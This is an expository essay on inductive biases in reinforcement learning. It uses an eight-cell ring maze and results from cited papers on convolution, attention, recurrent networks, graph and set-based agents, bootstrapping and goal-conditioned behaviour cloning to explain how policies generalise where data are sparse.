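# Inductive biases in reinforcement learning, and how policies generalise where the data are thin

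## Learning a policy from data, and what an inductive bias is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this from supervised learning, where an algorithm learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The rewards in reinforcement learning show how well a whole run of actions turned out, often many steps later, but not which action was right in each state.

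A robot trained in only one corridor has no data from the next one, but its controller will still output some action there. That action depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads the learner to select one solution over others that fit the same data equally well.

### A maze of eight cells

A small maze is enough to define the terms. It is a three-by-three grid with the middle cell walled off, so the eight open cells form a ring. The columns are lettered a to c from the left, and the rows are numbered 1 to 3 from the bottom. The agent starts in a1, at the bottom left, and has to reach c3, at the top right. It can move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Each step earns a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. The best it can do is reach the goal in four steps, by going either way round the ring.

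This is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a (possibly random) rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action. One recorded step, such as (a1, north, −1, a2), is a transition. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state.

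The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The return from some moment on is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 the four-step route has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −3.44. The value function V gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy. For the best policy in the maze it looks like this:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.90 | −1.00 | 0 (goal) |
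| 2 | −2.71 | wall | −1.00 |
| 1 | −3.44 (start) | −2.71 | −1.90 |

A state's value depends on the policy. A policy that always walks anticlockwise takes seven steps to reach the goal from b3, although b3 is right beside it, so the value of b3 under that policy is −5.22 instead of −1.

Neighbouring values hang together. The value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over whatever is random:

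V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation. For a1 it gives −1 + 0.9 × (−2.71) = −3.44, as in the table. The value of taking action a in state s is written Q(s, a) and is calculated the same way. Moving west from a1 leaves the agent in a1 because there is a wall, so Q(a1, west) = −1 + 0.9 × (−3.44) = −4.10. Most algorithms do not have the true V(s′), so they use their current estimate instead. This is called bootstrapping, and it introduces further assumptions.

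### Learning from a record

In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own transitions while it learns, so it can try an action and see what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself.

The simplest way to learn a policy from a fixed dataset is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with states as inputs and recorded actions as labels. Suppose the dataset holds ten visits to b3, eight of which went west because whoever recorded them was heading for a3. A cloned policy goes west from b3 about eight times in ten, which is the wrong direction for an agent heading for c3. An algorithm with accurate values can choose east, even though it is rarer in the data, because Q(b3, east) is −1 and Q(b3, west) is −2.71. But it has to learn those values from the same ten visits, and if all ten had gone west, nothing in the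 data would show where east leads.

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input alongside the state, so that one policy can serve many goals. The maze has 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of state and goal, and a dataset of a few walks will include only some of them. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, study how to learn such a policy from a fixed dataset of trajectories collected without any particular task in mind. The agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches the goal, so the policy should reach any goal in as few steps as possible. They attribute part of the difficulty to imperfect coverage, meaning that the dataset lacks some of the states a good policy would visit or the actions it would take there.

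### Two functions through the same points

Three data points lie on a straight line: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x³ − 3x² + 3x both pass through all of them. At x = 3, f gives 3 and g gives 9, and we cannot tell from the three points alone which is right.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses polynomials of this kind to distinguish two sorts of bias. A hard restriction allows only straight lines, while a soft bias allows higher powers of x but adds each squared coefficient to the loss, with a weight that grows with the power. If the weights are 2 for x, 4 for x² and 8 for x³, the penalty is 2 for f and 18 + 36 + 8 = 62 for g. The learner therefore chooses the line, but it could still switch to the cubic if a fourth point at (3, 9) were added. Wilson argues for the soft bias because real data rarely obey a restriction exactly.

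A straight line is not always the right choice. François-Lavet and colleagues fit the same noisy sample with a polynomial of degree 1, which misses even the training points, and one of degree 10, which follows them closely but is inaccurate between them.

Policies have the same problem. Suppose the dataset contains many walks north through a2 and none through c2, the matching cell on the other side of the maze. A policy that goes north in both cells agrees with every recorded transition, but so does one that goes north in a2 and south in c2, and only the first is useful for reaching c3.

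### Why every learner has one

Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without bias cannot generalise at all. His definition of bias, quoted in a 1995 survey by Gordon and desJardins, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. If a learner considers every possible way of sorting objects into two classes and discards only those that contradict its examples, exactly half of the remaining sortings will put any new object in one class and half in the other, so the examples give no basis for classifying it. Riddle's 1998 lecture notes define inductive bias in logical terms, as a minimal set of assertions that, added to the training examples, would let one deduce the learner's answers on new cases.

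The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, make this precise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner knows whether six of the kinds taste good. There are four possibilities for the other two, and whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two of them, and none right in the last. Its average error is therefore one half, as is that of any other learner, including one that bets against the pattern. The average error is higher when there are more than two possible answers. By the formula in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), a learner that must choose one of four labels, such as the four moves in the maze, is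 wrong on average in three out of four unseen cases.

Wolpert took this to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that reading, and they seem right to. The average gives every possible labelling of the unseen cases the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the observed cases carry no information about the unseen ones, and under that assumption every learner does equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on averaging, which is that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), how much this matters in practice depends on which problems the world presents and how well the learner's bias fits them.

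Standard learning theory assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, point out that this assumption fails for a reinforcement learning agent, because its own actions change what it observes next. A new policy leads the agent into states that the old one seldom visited, so the agent has little data about them and its choices there depend more on its inductive bias.

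### Where a bias can sit

*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) lists many sources of inductive bias, from the layers of a network to data augmentation and the optimisation algorithm. Here it helps to distinguish five places where bias can enter.

The most familiar source of inductive bias is the architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner also applies in the others.

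The training objective is another source of inductive bias. Wilson's penalty on high powers is an example, and so is the discount factor, since an agent trained with a low γ will prefer quick rewards to large distant ones. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) discusses the common practice of clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1. If every non-zero reward is larger than one, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it is rewarded, regardless of the size of the rewards.

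The optimiser and the starting weights also contribute to the inductive bias. *Identity Crisis* (2019) studies networks trained to copy their input. With a single training image, a network that always outputs that image fits perfectly, and so does one that copies any input. Depth, initial weights and training settings determined where between these two a network ended up. Starting weights can even matter more than the architecture. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports that randomly initialised networks of different designs performed very differently on a task of learning concepts over sixteen objects, but about equally well once their starting weights came from prior training on many similar concepts.

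Training data can also supply an inductive bias. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise". In the maze, for example, reflecting a recorded walk towards c3 across the diagonal from a1 to c3 swaps north with east and south with west, and gives a second valid walk. Adding the reflected walks to the dataset teaches the policy much the same thing as building the symmetry into the network.

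The last place is the interface between agent and environment, meaning what the agent observes and what counts as one action. Hessel and colleagues note that most agents for Atari video games receive a shrunken, greyscale version of the screen and repeat each chosen action a fixed number of times. In the maze, a designer could hide the coordinates and show the agent only the walls around it and the direction of the goal. Near c3, the same move works in cells a2 and c2 anyway, and an agent that sees little more than the two side walls can apply what it learned in one to the other.

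Comparisons between vision, language and reinforcement learning usually focus on architecture. That is fair for vision, where the architecture is convolution, and for language, where it is the transformer, the standard network for text. But a reinforcement learning agent can use either network unchanged, so we have to look for its characteristic assumptions mainly in the objective, the interface and the way the data were produced. François-Lavet and colleagues also count hierarchical learning, in which one policy sets subtasks for another, among the means of improving generalisation. It changes both the architecture and the objective, so it does not belong to a single category.

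### Is the notion too vague to use?

In *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan* (2021), Hector Geffner, who works on automated planning, doubts that talk of inductive biases helps researchers build systems. He complains that when a model fails to generalise, researchers call for "the right bias", turn an intuition into a new network or loss function, and compare it with a baseline. Even if the score improves, he argues, they still have not said what the network was supposed to learn. He considers the term precise when it refers to the transformations that leave a function's output unchanged, but finds most uses less precise.

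Geffner's alternative is to first choose a formal language whose expressions have a known meaning, and then learn representations in it. His example is a grid in which an agent has to carry packages to a target cell. A policy in this language consists of rules over a few features of the state: whether the agent holds a package, the distance to the nearest package, the distance to the target, and the number of packages left. Four rules are enough for this task. An agent with empty hands moves closer to the nearest package, and picks it up on reaching it. An agent holding a package moves closer to the target, and drops the package there. These rules work for any size of grid and any number of packages, and their meaning makes it clear why. Geffner wrote this policy by hand, but he also describes how to learn such policies. Each candidate feature gets a weight that grows with its complexity,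 and the learner searches for the set of features with the lowest total weight that supports a policy solving all the training problems.

The ring maze would need only one rule, "if the distance to the goal is above zero, reduce it", and the same rule would hold in any other maze. The difficulty is obtaining the distance, since someone has to supply a description of the maze from which to compute it. Geffner names extracting such variables from raw observations as a key obstacle, though he expects it to be overcome. He also says that the language defines a heavily biased space of hypotheses, and considers this an advantage because the bias is explicit.

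The complaint still applies. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, replaced the fixed nonlinear functions inside small transformers with learned curves, defined by 128 numbers in all and tuned on one kind of text. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard functions on ordinary language and code, while curves tuned on language still did well on mathematics. These results, from more than 6,000 trained models, are a clear measurement of bias, but the paper leaves largely unstated what assumptions about mathematics the curves encode.

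We can partly answer Geffner by stating where each bias sits and what it prefers. For example, a bias sits in the interface if the policy receives the surrounding walls and the direction of the goal, but no coordinates, so that it must act alike wherever these match. From this we can predict that walks through a2 will help in c2, whereas we can predict nothing from "the agent needs more structure". We can also predict a failure. If we put a wall between b3 and c3 and set the goal at b3, the agent should still go north from a2, but from c2 it must now go south and around the ring. The policy can't tell these cases apart, because the walls beside the agent look the same and the goal lies one row up in both. The exact content of the bias matters here, since a policy that also received left and right could distinguish the two cells. Some biases are harder to state this way. Goyal and Bengio concede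 that a learner's preferences are sometimes implicit and unintended, and nobody can yet write down the content of much of what the optimiser contributes.

Stating biases this way makes it possible to answer three questions, at least in outline. Which assumptions enter reinforcement learning through its objectives, its interfaces and its borrowed networks? Why does a policy learned from data go wrong where useful transitions are rare or missing? Can a hierarchy of representations, like the one Wibault and colleagues propose, let an agent use what it learned in one part of the maze to make up for poor data in another?

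## What convolutional networks and transformers assume

Many of the assumptions that convolutional networks and transformers bring to reinforcement learning are symmetries, so we can state them exactly.

Let T be a transformation of the input, such as shifting an image one pixel to the right, and let T′ be the matching transformation of the output. A function f is equivariant to T if f(Tx) = T′f(x) for every input x, so it makes no difference whether we transform before or after computing f. It is invariant to T if f(Tx) = f(x) for every x, so the transformation leaves the output unchanged. A program that outlines the cat in a photograph should be equivariant to shifts, because the outline should move with the cat, but a program that only reports whether there is a cat should be invariant to them.

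### Convolution

A filter that subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour, counting anything beyond the edge as 0, turns the row 0 0 5 5 0 0 into 0 0 5 0 −5 0, which marks where the bright patch begins and ends. If the patch moves one pixel to the right, the output shifts with it to 0 0 0 5 0 −5. The largest value is 5 both times, so taking the maximum at the end gives an invariant function.

In general, a convolution computes the output at position i as

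yᵢ = Σₖ wₖ xᵢ₊ₖ

If we shift the input by one, so that x′ᵢ = xᵢ₋₁, the new output at i is Σₖ wₖ xᵢ₋₁₊ₖ, which is the old output at i − 1. This equality holds because the weights wₖ are the same at every position, and it would fail if each position had its own weights. It also fails at the border. If the bright patch moves right once more, the −5 drops off the end of the row.

A convolution is also local, meaning that k runs only over a few neighbours, typically a 3 by 3 square in an image. Equivariance doesn't require locality, which is a separate assumption that the first things worth knowing about a pixel are in its immediate surroundings. Later layers combine the results of earlier ones and so use information from a larger area of the image.

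Together the two assumptions greatly reduce the number of weights. A 3 by 3 filter has 9 weights. A dense layer, which has a separate weight for each pair of input and output, needs 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 to map a 32 by 32 image to an output of the same size. A layer that is local but doesn't share weights needs 9 for each of the 1,024 positions, or 9,216.

### How much data the assumptions save

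A wide enough dense network can imitate a convolution by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the same few weights at every position. Convolutional networks must therefore need fewer examples because of which solution training finds, and not only because they have fewer weights. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that for some tasks dense networks need many more examples.

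The proof starts from a symmetry of training. Suppose we multiply every image, in both the training and test sets, by the same orthogonal matrix. This rotates or reflects the space of images, so each new "pixel" is a mixture of the old ones. A dense network that starts from Gaussian random weights and learns by ordinary gradient descent will make the same predictions, apart from differences due to the random starting weights. Its training therefore makes no use of the inputs being pixels, or of some pixels being neighbours.

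In one of their warm-up examples, each input has d pixels, exactly one of which is lit, with a value of +1 or −1, and the label is that value. Because of the symmetry, the network's prediction for a new input can depend only on the inner products between that input and the training inputs. If the new input's lit pixel was never lit in training, these products are all zero, so the network has to give the same answer whether the pixel is +1 or −1. With fewer than d/2 training examples, this happens for at least half of new inputs, so the error is at least one quarter. A convolutional network with a one-pixel filter whose outputs are added up has only one weight to learn, and one example is enough to determine its sign.

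In the main theorem, each input consists of 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the first d have a larger sum of squares than the last d. Any learner with the rotation symmetry needs on the order of d² examples to bring its error below a certain constant. The number of examples a two-layer convolutional network needs depends on the desired accuracy but not on d.

The theorem covers gradient descent with or without momentum, and with the usual penalty on squared weights. It doesn't cover Adam and AdaGrad, popular optimisers that break the rotation symmetry by adjusting the step size for each weight separately. Dense networks trained with these still treat the pixels as interchangeable, and Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap between them and convolutional networks. The task is to tell two adjacent lit pixels from two that are separated, on a row of d pixels.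 A dense network trained this way needs at least d/10 examples, or 103 for a row of 1,024 pixels, to get its expected error down to a quarter. Nine examples are enough to give a convolutional network a 99% probability of making no errors, however long the row is.

These tasks were designed to make the gap provable, and the theorems do not give its size for tasks such as recognising cats. But the gap persisted when small colour photographs replaced the Gaussian inputs and the task was to decide whether the first colour channel was stronger than the second.

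### Attention

A transformer works on a collection of elements, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, each represented by a vector. In a layer of self-attention, every element produces three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each element's query with the keys of all the elements, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and d as the length of a key, the output is

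A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If an element's scores with three elements are 0, 0 and 0.69, the exponentials are about 1, 1 and 2, so the weights are about ¼, ¼ and ½. If the three values are the single numbers 4, 8 and 2, the output is their weighted sum, which is about 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

Listing the three elements in a different order would still give 4, because each score depends only on the two elements it compares, and a sum doesn't depend on order. Shuffling all the elements therefore shuffles the outputs in the same way, which makes self-attention equivariant to permutations. Without further information it could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Designers therefore add a position code to each element, a vector that depends on where the element stands. (Many language models also stop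 each word from attending to later ones, which gives away something about order as well.)

A transformer also shares weights, since the same matrices produce the queries, keys and values at every position, however many there are. But it does not assume locality. Every element can receive information from every other in a single layer, whereas a 3 by 3 convolution passes information only one pixel further with each layer.

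These assumptions are weaker than a convolution's, but they are still a bias. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) lists some preferences that earlier researchers identified. Transformers favour functions that treat their inputs symmetrically, tend to concentrate attention on a few elements, and suit copying tasks better than state-space models, which are networks that read a sequence step by step. Some image networks assume even less, because they replace attention with dense layers that mix the patches.

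### Whether more data makes the assumptions unnecessary

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested how far a transformer could get on images with almost no built-in knowledge of images. They cut each picture into square patches and fed the patches to a standard transformer as if they were words. The position codes initially held no information about which patches were neighbours, so the network had to learn every spatial relation from examples.

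When trained only on ImageNet, a labelled collection of 1.3 million images, this vision transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of comparable size. The order reversed when Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the networks on 303 million images from a Google collection before fine-tuning them on ImageNet. The largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection, and used about a quarter of the computation. The researchers concluded that large-scale training matters more than inductive bias.

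That conclusion goes further than later results support. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that a modernised convolutional network matched or beat a transformer of similar size, even after training on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a web-scale set of labelled images and matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. Their best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. On this evidence, large datasets let transformers catch up with convolutional networks, but the convolutional assumptions did not hold those networks back.

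Hugo Touvron and colleagues also challenged the claim that transformers need huge datasets. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), they responded to the 2020 result by training a transformer partly to imitate the outputs of a convolutional network. This weakens the claim, but the transformer still got some help from convolution, through its training signal rather than its architecture.

Recent papers mostly agree that the better architecture depends on the amount of data. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons as favouring convolutional networks when data are limited and transformers when data are ample. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) likewise reports that transformers can reach higher performance after large-scale training. Both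 statements summarise other people's work, and neither quite fits the result of Smith and colleagues. *IBiT* (2025) adds an experiment on small datasets, in which learned masks that push attention towards convolution-like patterns made a vision transformer significantly more accurate.

*nnFoundation* (2026) trained convolutional networks and transformers on hundreds of thousands of three-dimensional medical scans. The convolutional networks were stronger on local tasks and the transformers on global ones. Making the transformers larger improved them substantially, but larger convolutional networks showed no consistent benefit. The developers kept a small convolutional network and a large transformer.

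A built-in assumption may keep its advantage for longer where the symmetry is exact, as in physics. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) compared a plain transformer with EquiformerV2, a network equivariant to rotations in three dimensions, at predicting material properties. The transformer's validation loss was still eight times as high as EquiformerV2's with a large computing budget, though there were too few experiments to establish how the transformer would improve with more compute.

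### Keeping track of a state

Agents have to deal with more than images. Suppose the agent in the ring maze of eight cells cannot see its coordinates and remembers only the moves it has made. If we number the cells clockwise from 0 to 7, each clockwise step adds 1 and each anticlockwise step subtracts 1, so the agent's position is the running total modulo 8.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples transformers and recurrent networks need to learn sums of this kind. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries everything it remembers in a single hidden state. It cannot go back to earlier inputs, so it has to update that state at each step, using the same weights each time. The researchers call this an induction bias, after the step from n to n + 1 in a proof by induction. A transformer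 can look back at the whole sequence and work out the answer from scratch each time.

The training data came in three formats. For the sequence 2 1 0 3 4 with sums modulo 5, the first format gives only the final answer, 0. In the second, chain of thought, the network writes out the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0 after reading the whole sequence. In the third, it gives each total as soon as it has read the corresponding number. For every combination of task and format, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 training runs succeeded. Test sequences came from the same distribution as the training sequences, so the experiment did not test how well the networks cope with unfamiliar lengths.

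With modulus 2, where the task is to say whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and with only the final answer as a label, the networks needed the following numbers of examples:

| Longest sequence | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, six layers | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| Recurrent network (LSTM), one layer | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |

Running totals helped the transformer, but how much they helped depended heavily on the format. With modulus 5 and sequences of up to 20 numbers, it needed about 1,700 examples with chain of thought and about 2 million when it had to give each total immediately. Recurrent networks, by contrast, did best when they could give each total immediately, and did poorly when they had to read the whole sequence first and then reconstruct the steps from memory.

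The paper also tests whether learning one length helps with another. The measure is the total number of examples that separate networks needed, one network for each length, divided by the number that a single network needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio above 1 means that learning one length helps with others. For transformers with chain of thought the ratio was 0.28, so the single network needed about three and a half times as many examples as the separate ones combined. Recurrent networks scored far above 1 in the two formats that suited them.

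These results come from small networks trained on artificial tasks. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that learning to control robots or software could be even harder for transformers, but they did not test this. Large pretrained transformers also start from very different weights. The finding most likely to apply to other networks is that a network can fit examples of every length in its training data without learning a single rule that covers them all.

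### The same networks inside an agent

Several groups have directly compared these architectures in reinforcement learning agents. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment with Box-World, a game on a 12 by 12 pixel grid in which coloured keys open boxes with locks of the same colour. Most boxes contain another key, one contains the gem that the agent must collect, and opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable. One agent processed the picture with two convolutional layers, labelled each position with its coordinates, and then applied self-attention between all positions. The control agent had further convolutional layers instead of self-attention.

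Both agents trained on levels that required opening up to four boxes. The attention agent solved over 98% of them and the convolutional agent under 75%. The difference was much larger on levels unlike those in training. On levels that required opening 6, 8 or 10 boxes, the attention agent solved more than 88%, while the convolutional agent solved 5% of those with 6 boxes and none with 8 or 10. When the route to the gem required a combination of key and lock that had appeared in training only on wrong paths, the attention agent solved 97% of levels and the convolutional agent 13%.

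The result makes sense because whether a key fits a lock doesn't depend on how far apart they are, and attention compares the two in one step, with the same learned weights wherever they are. When Zambaldi and colleagues inspected the attention weights, they found that keys attended mostly to the locks they could open. But they had designed Box-World to require this kind of reasoning, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other games.

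In *Grid-to-Graph*, Jiang, Minervini and colleagues (2021) tried to choose the assumptions more finely. They turned each cell of a grid into a node of a graph and connected pairs of cells with labelled relations, such as "immediately to the right of". All pairs with the same label share weights. The relations between adjacent cells are enough to reproduce a 3 by 3 convolution, apart from a scaling factor. Jiang and colleagues then added relations that hold at any distance, such as "somewhere to the left of" and "in the same row or column".

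In one test, agents had to reach a goal without falling into rivers of lava. After training on maps with two rivers, the graph agent and a convolutional agent both earned an average return of 0.958. On maps with three rivers, the graph agent's return fell to 0.942 and the convolutional agent's to 0.790. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the graph agent's long-range relations may carry information across the map more easily. They also suggest that the convolutional agent may lose much of its inductive bias in its final dense layers, which have separate weights for each position. An agent with convolutional layers may therefore not, as a whole, be equivariant or invariant to shifts.

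The graph agent did much worse when portals replaced the gaps in the rivers. It had never used a portal, and adding the portal connections to its graph by hand was not enough to make up for that. Its return was only 0.096, compared with 0.040 for a convolutional agent that had no information about the portals.

For robots that handle several objects, the relevant symmetry is that the order in which we list the objects should not matter. Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, define a class of decision problems in which every object has its own goal, and in which rewards and dynamics stay the same if we reorder the pairs of object and goal. They prove that the best policy must then be invariant to that reordering. A dense network has to learn this from data. A Deep Sets network has it built in, because it applies one function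 φ to each pair, adds up the results and passes the sum to a second function ρ:

π(s, g) = ρ( Σᵢ φ(u, eᵢ, gᵢ) )

Here u is the robot's state, eᵢ is the state of object i, and gᵢ is the goal for that object. Self-attention followed by a sum has the same invariance, and also lets each object's representation depend on the other objects before the sum.

In simulation, a robot arm had to push three cubes to their targets. After imitating 5,000 expert demonstrations, the dense network had a success rate close to zero and the self-attention network had one close to 100%. Invariant policies trained by reinforcement learning on three objects also worked with up to six, although self-attention did poorly with only one, perhaps because it had come to depend on there being several. In another test, policies learned pushing and stacking as separate tasks and then had to push one cube into place and stack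 another on it. The dense network succeeded about 5% of the time, though it managed more than 35% on the tasks it had trained on, while the self-attention policy exceeded 60%. The cubes in the pushing tasks passed through each other, but when Zhou and colleagues turned collisions on, self-attention did much better than Deep Sets with three cubes, as we would expect if interactions between the cubes matter.

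In the last example, convolutional filters slide through time as well as across the picture. Procgen is a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically, and agents usually train on 200 levels of a game and then play on unseen ones. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave an agent the last 8 frames instead of only the current one and used three-dimensional convolutions. They then doubled the number of filters and increased the number of frames to 16. On unseen levels, the average shortfall from a normalised score of 1 fell from 0.58 to 0.36. They did not test these last two changes separately, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

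Those experiments used VSOP, a learning algorithm designed to explore more effectively. Jesson and Jiang also tried the first change, to 8 frames and three-dimensional convolutions, in an agent trained with PPO, a more common algorithm. The change did not bring the same improvement, and the agent did worse on some games. They suspect that PPO did not collect enough informative data to benefit from the change, but they haven't tested this explanation.

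### What the architecture leaves open

All of these assumptions concern the form of the input, not what the agent's actions do. Suppose we swap the labels "north" and "south" throughout a dataset from the ring maze. A standard policy network has one output for each action, and the initial weights for every output are drawn at random in the same way. Training on the relabelled data will therefore give the same kind of policy with the two labels swapped. Li and colleagues' argument about inputs thus applies to outputs too, whether the layers before them use convolutions or attention. Before training, nothing in the network's design links "north" to moving up the picture any more than to moving down it.

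Convolutional networks and transformers assume little about an agent's goals. The network used by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to an exception, because it receives each object together with its own goal. But the designer supplies that pairing, and with different rewards the same network could learn to push every cube away from its target. Jiang and colleagues note that their graphs cannot express symmetries that involve states and actions together, which require other constructions.

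## What reinforcement learning algorithms assume

Jakob Foerster, who works at Oxford, wrote in a post on X in May that reinforcement learning "has largely been a consumer of a deep learning toolkit" developed for supervised learning (Foerster, 2026). He goes on to mention recent work on hierarchical representations made specifically for reinforcement learning, which seems to be the paper he co-wrote with Wibault and colleagues.

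His claim is plausible for networks. The agents in Box-World and Procgen used convolution and attention much as image classifiers do, and *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) lists the convergence of network architectures as a notable trend in artificial intelligence. But an agent also needs an algorithm to train its network, and the usual algorithms make assumptions about states, time and reward that aren't needed to train an image classifier.

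### The Markov property

Most algorithms assume the Markov property. If two histories end in the same state, the algorithm gives them the same value and the same choice of action. This greatly reduces what there is to learn. After ten moves in the ring maze, the agent may have followed any of 4¹⁰ (about a million) sequences, but it is in one of only eight cells.

Whether the assumption is true depends on what the designer includes in the state. A single frame of a video game can show where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Agents for Atari games therefore usually receive the last four frames. The alternative is a recurrent network, which builds its own summary of the history.

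### Bootstrapping and stitching

Temporal-difference learning is the general name for learning values by bootstrapping. Its best-known form is Q-learning, which, after a transition from s to s′ with reward r, moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Monte Carlo methods don't bootstrap. They train the estimate towards the return that the agent actually received after taking the action.

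Suppose a dataset contains two trajectories. One goes from A to B to C and earns nothing. The other goes from D to B to E and earns a reward of 1 on entering E. The episodes end at C and E, and the discount factor is 0.9. If all estimates start at zero and we set each one directly to its target, the first pass through the data gives the step from B to E a value of 1 and the step from B to C a value of 0. On the second pass, the step from A to B gets 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 0) = 0.9. The agent will now go from A through B to E, stitching together a route that neither trajectory contains.

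A Monte Carlo method averages the returns recorded after A. The only such return is 0, so the method gives the step from A to B a value of 0. Adding a thousand more copies of the same two trajectories would not change that value.

The value of 0.9 depends on both bootstrapping and the maximum. If we replace the maximum with an average over the actions recorded at B, the step from A to B gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. So bootstrapping is enough to connect A with the reward at E, and the maximum adds the assumption that the agent will pick the better exit when it reaches B. (A maximum over uncertain estimates also favours those that are too high, which causes trouble for actions missing from the data.)

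Stitching is valid only if B is the same state in both trajectories. Suppose E lies behind a locked door, and the agent picks up the key at D. If the dataset records only locations, Q-learning still gives the step from A to B a value of 0.9, although an agent coming from A has no key and cannot reach E. The Monte Carlo estimate of 0 is then correct. If the state also records whether the agent has the key, the two trajectories are in different states at B, and Q-learning no longer joins them there.

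### Imitating whatever led to the goal

Some methods, such as outcome-conditional behaviour cloning, use a purely supervised objective. This method picks a state from a recorded trajectory, treats a later state of the same trajectory as the goal, and trains the policy to output the recorded action. From the two trajectories above, the policy learns to go from A to B when its goal is B or C, but it gets no training example with A as the state and E as the goal.

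Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, describe this as a problem of combinatorial generalisation, where the policy has to handle a state and a goal that each occur in the data but never together. They prove with a similar five-state example that the problem can persist even with infinite data. In our example, an agent that imitated the recorded actions and ignored the goals would leave B for E half the time, so it would sometimes get from A to E. But the training pairs come from the original trajectories, none of which will go from A to E, however many we collect. The test distribution therefore differs from the training distribution, and the usual guarantees for supervised learning don't apply.

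Earlier experiments seemed to contradict this, because outcome-conditional cloning did well on maze datasets meant to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs in those datasets also occurred in training. They collected new datasets in which each recorded policy kept to its own region of the maze, then tested two cloning methods on routes between regions. Both RvS, which uses a dense network, and Decision Transformer, which uses a transformer, struggled. Ten times as much data hardly improved the transformer's stitching, and adding layers had no effect.

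To fix this, they grouped similar states into clusters. They then sometimes replaced a training goal with a later state from another trajectory that passed through the goal's cluster. In our example, E from the second trajectory replaces B as the goal in the first, which gives the policy the missing example of going from A to B when the goal is E. Across ten environments, this improved results by a factor of up to 2.5. However, the method requires a measure of distance between states, which may be hard to find for complex observations. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead adds the probability of reaching the goal to the supervised method and maximises it, without using dynamic programming.

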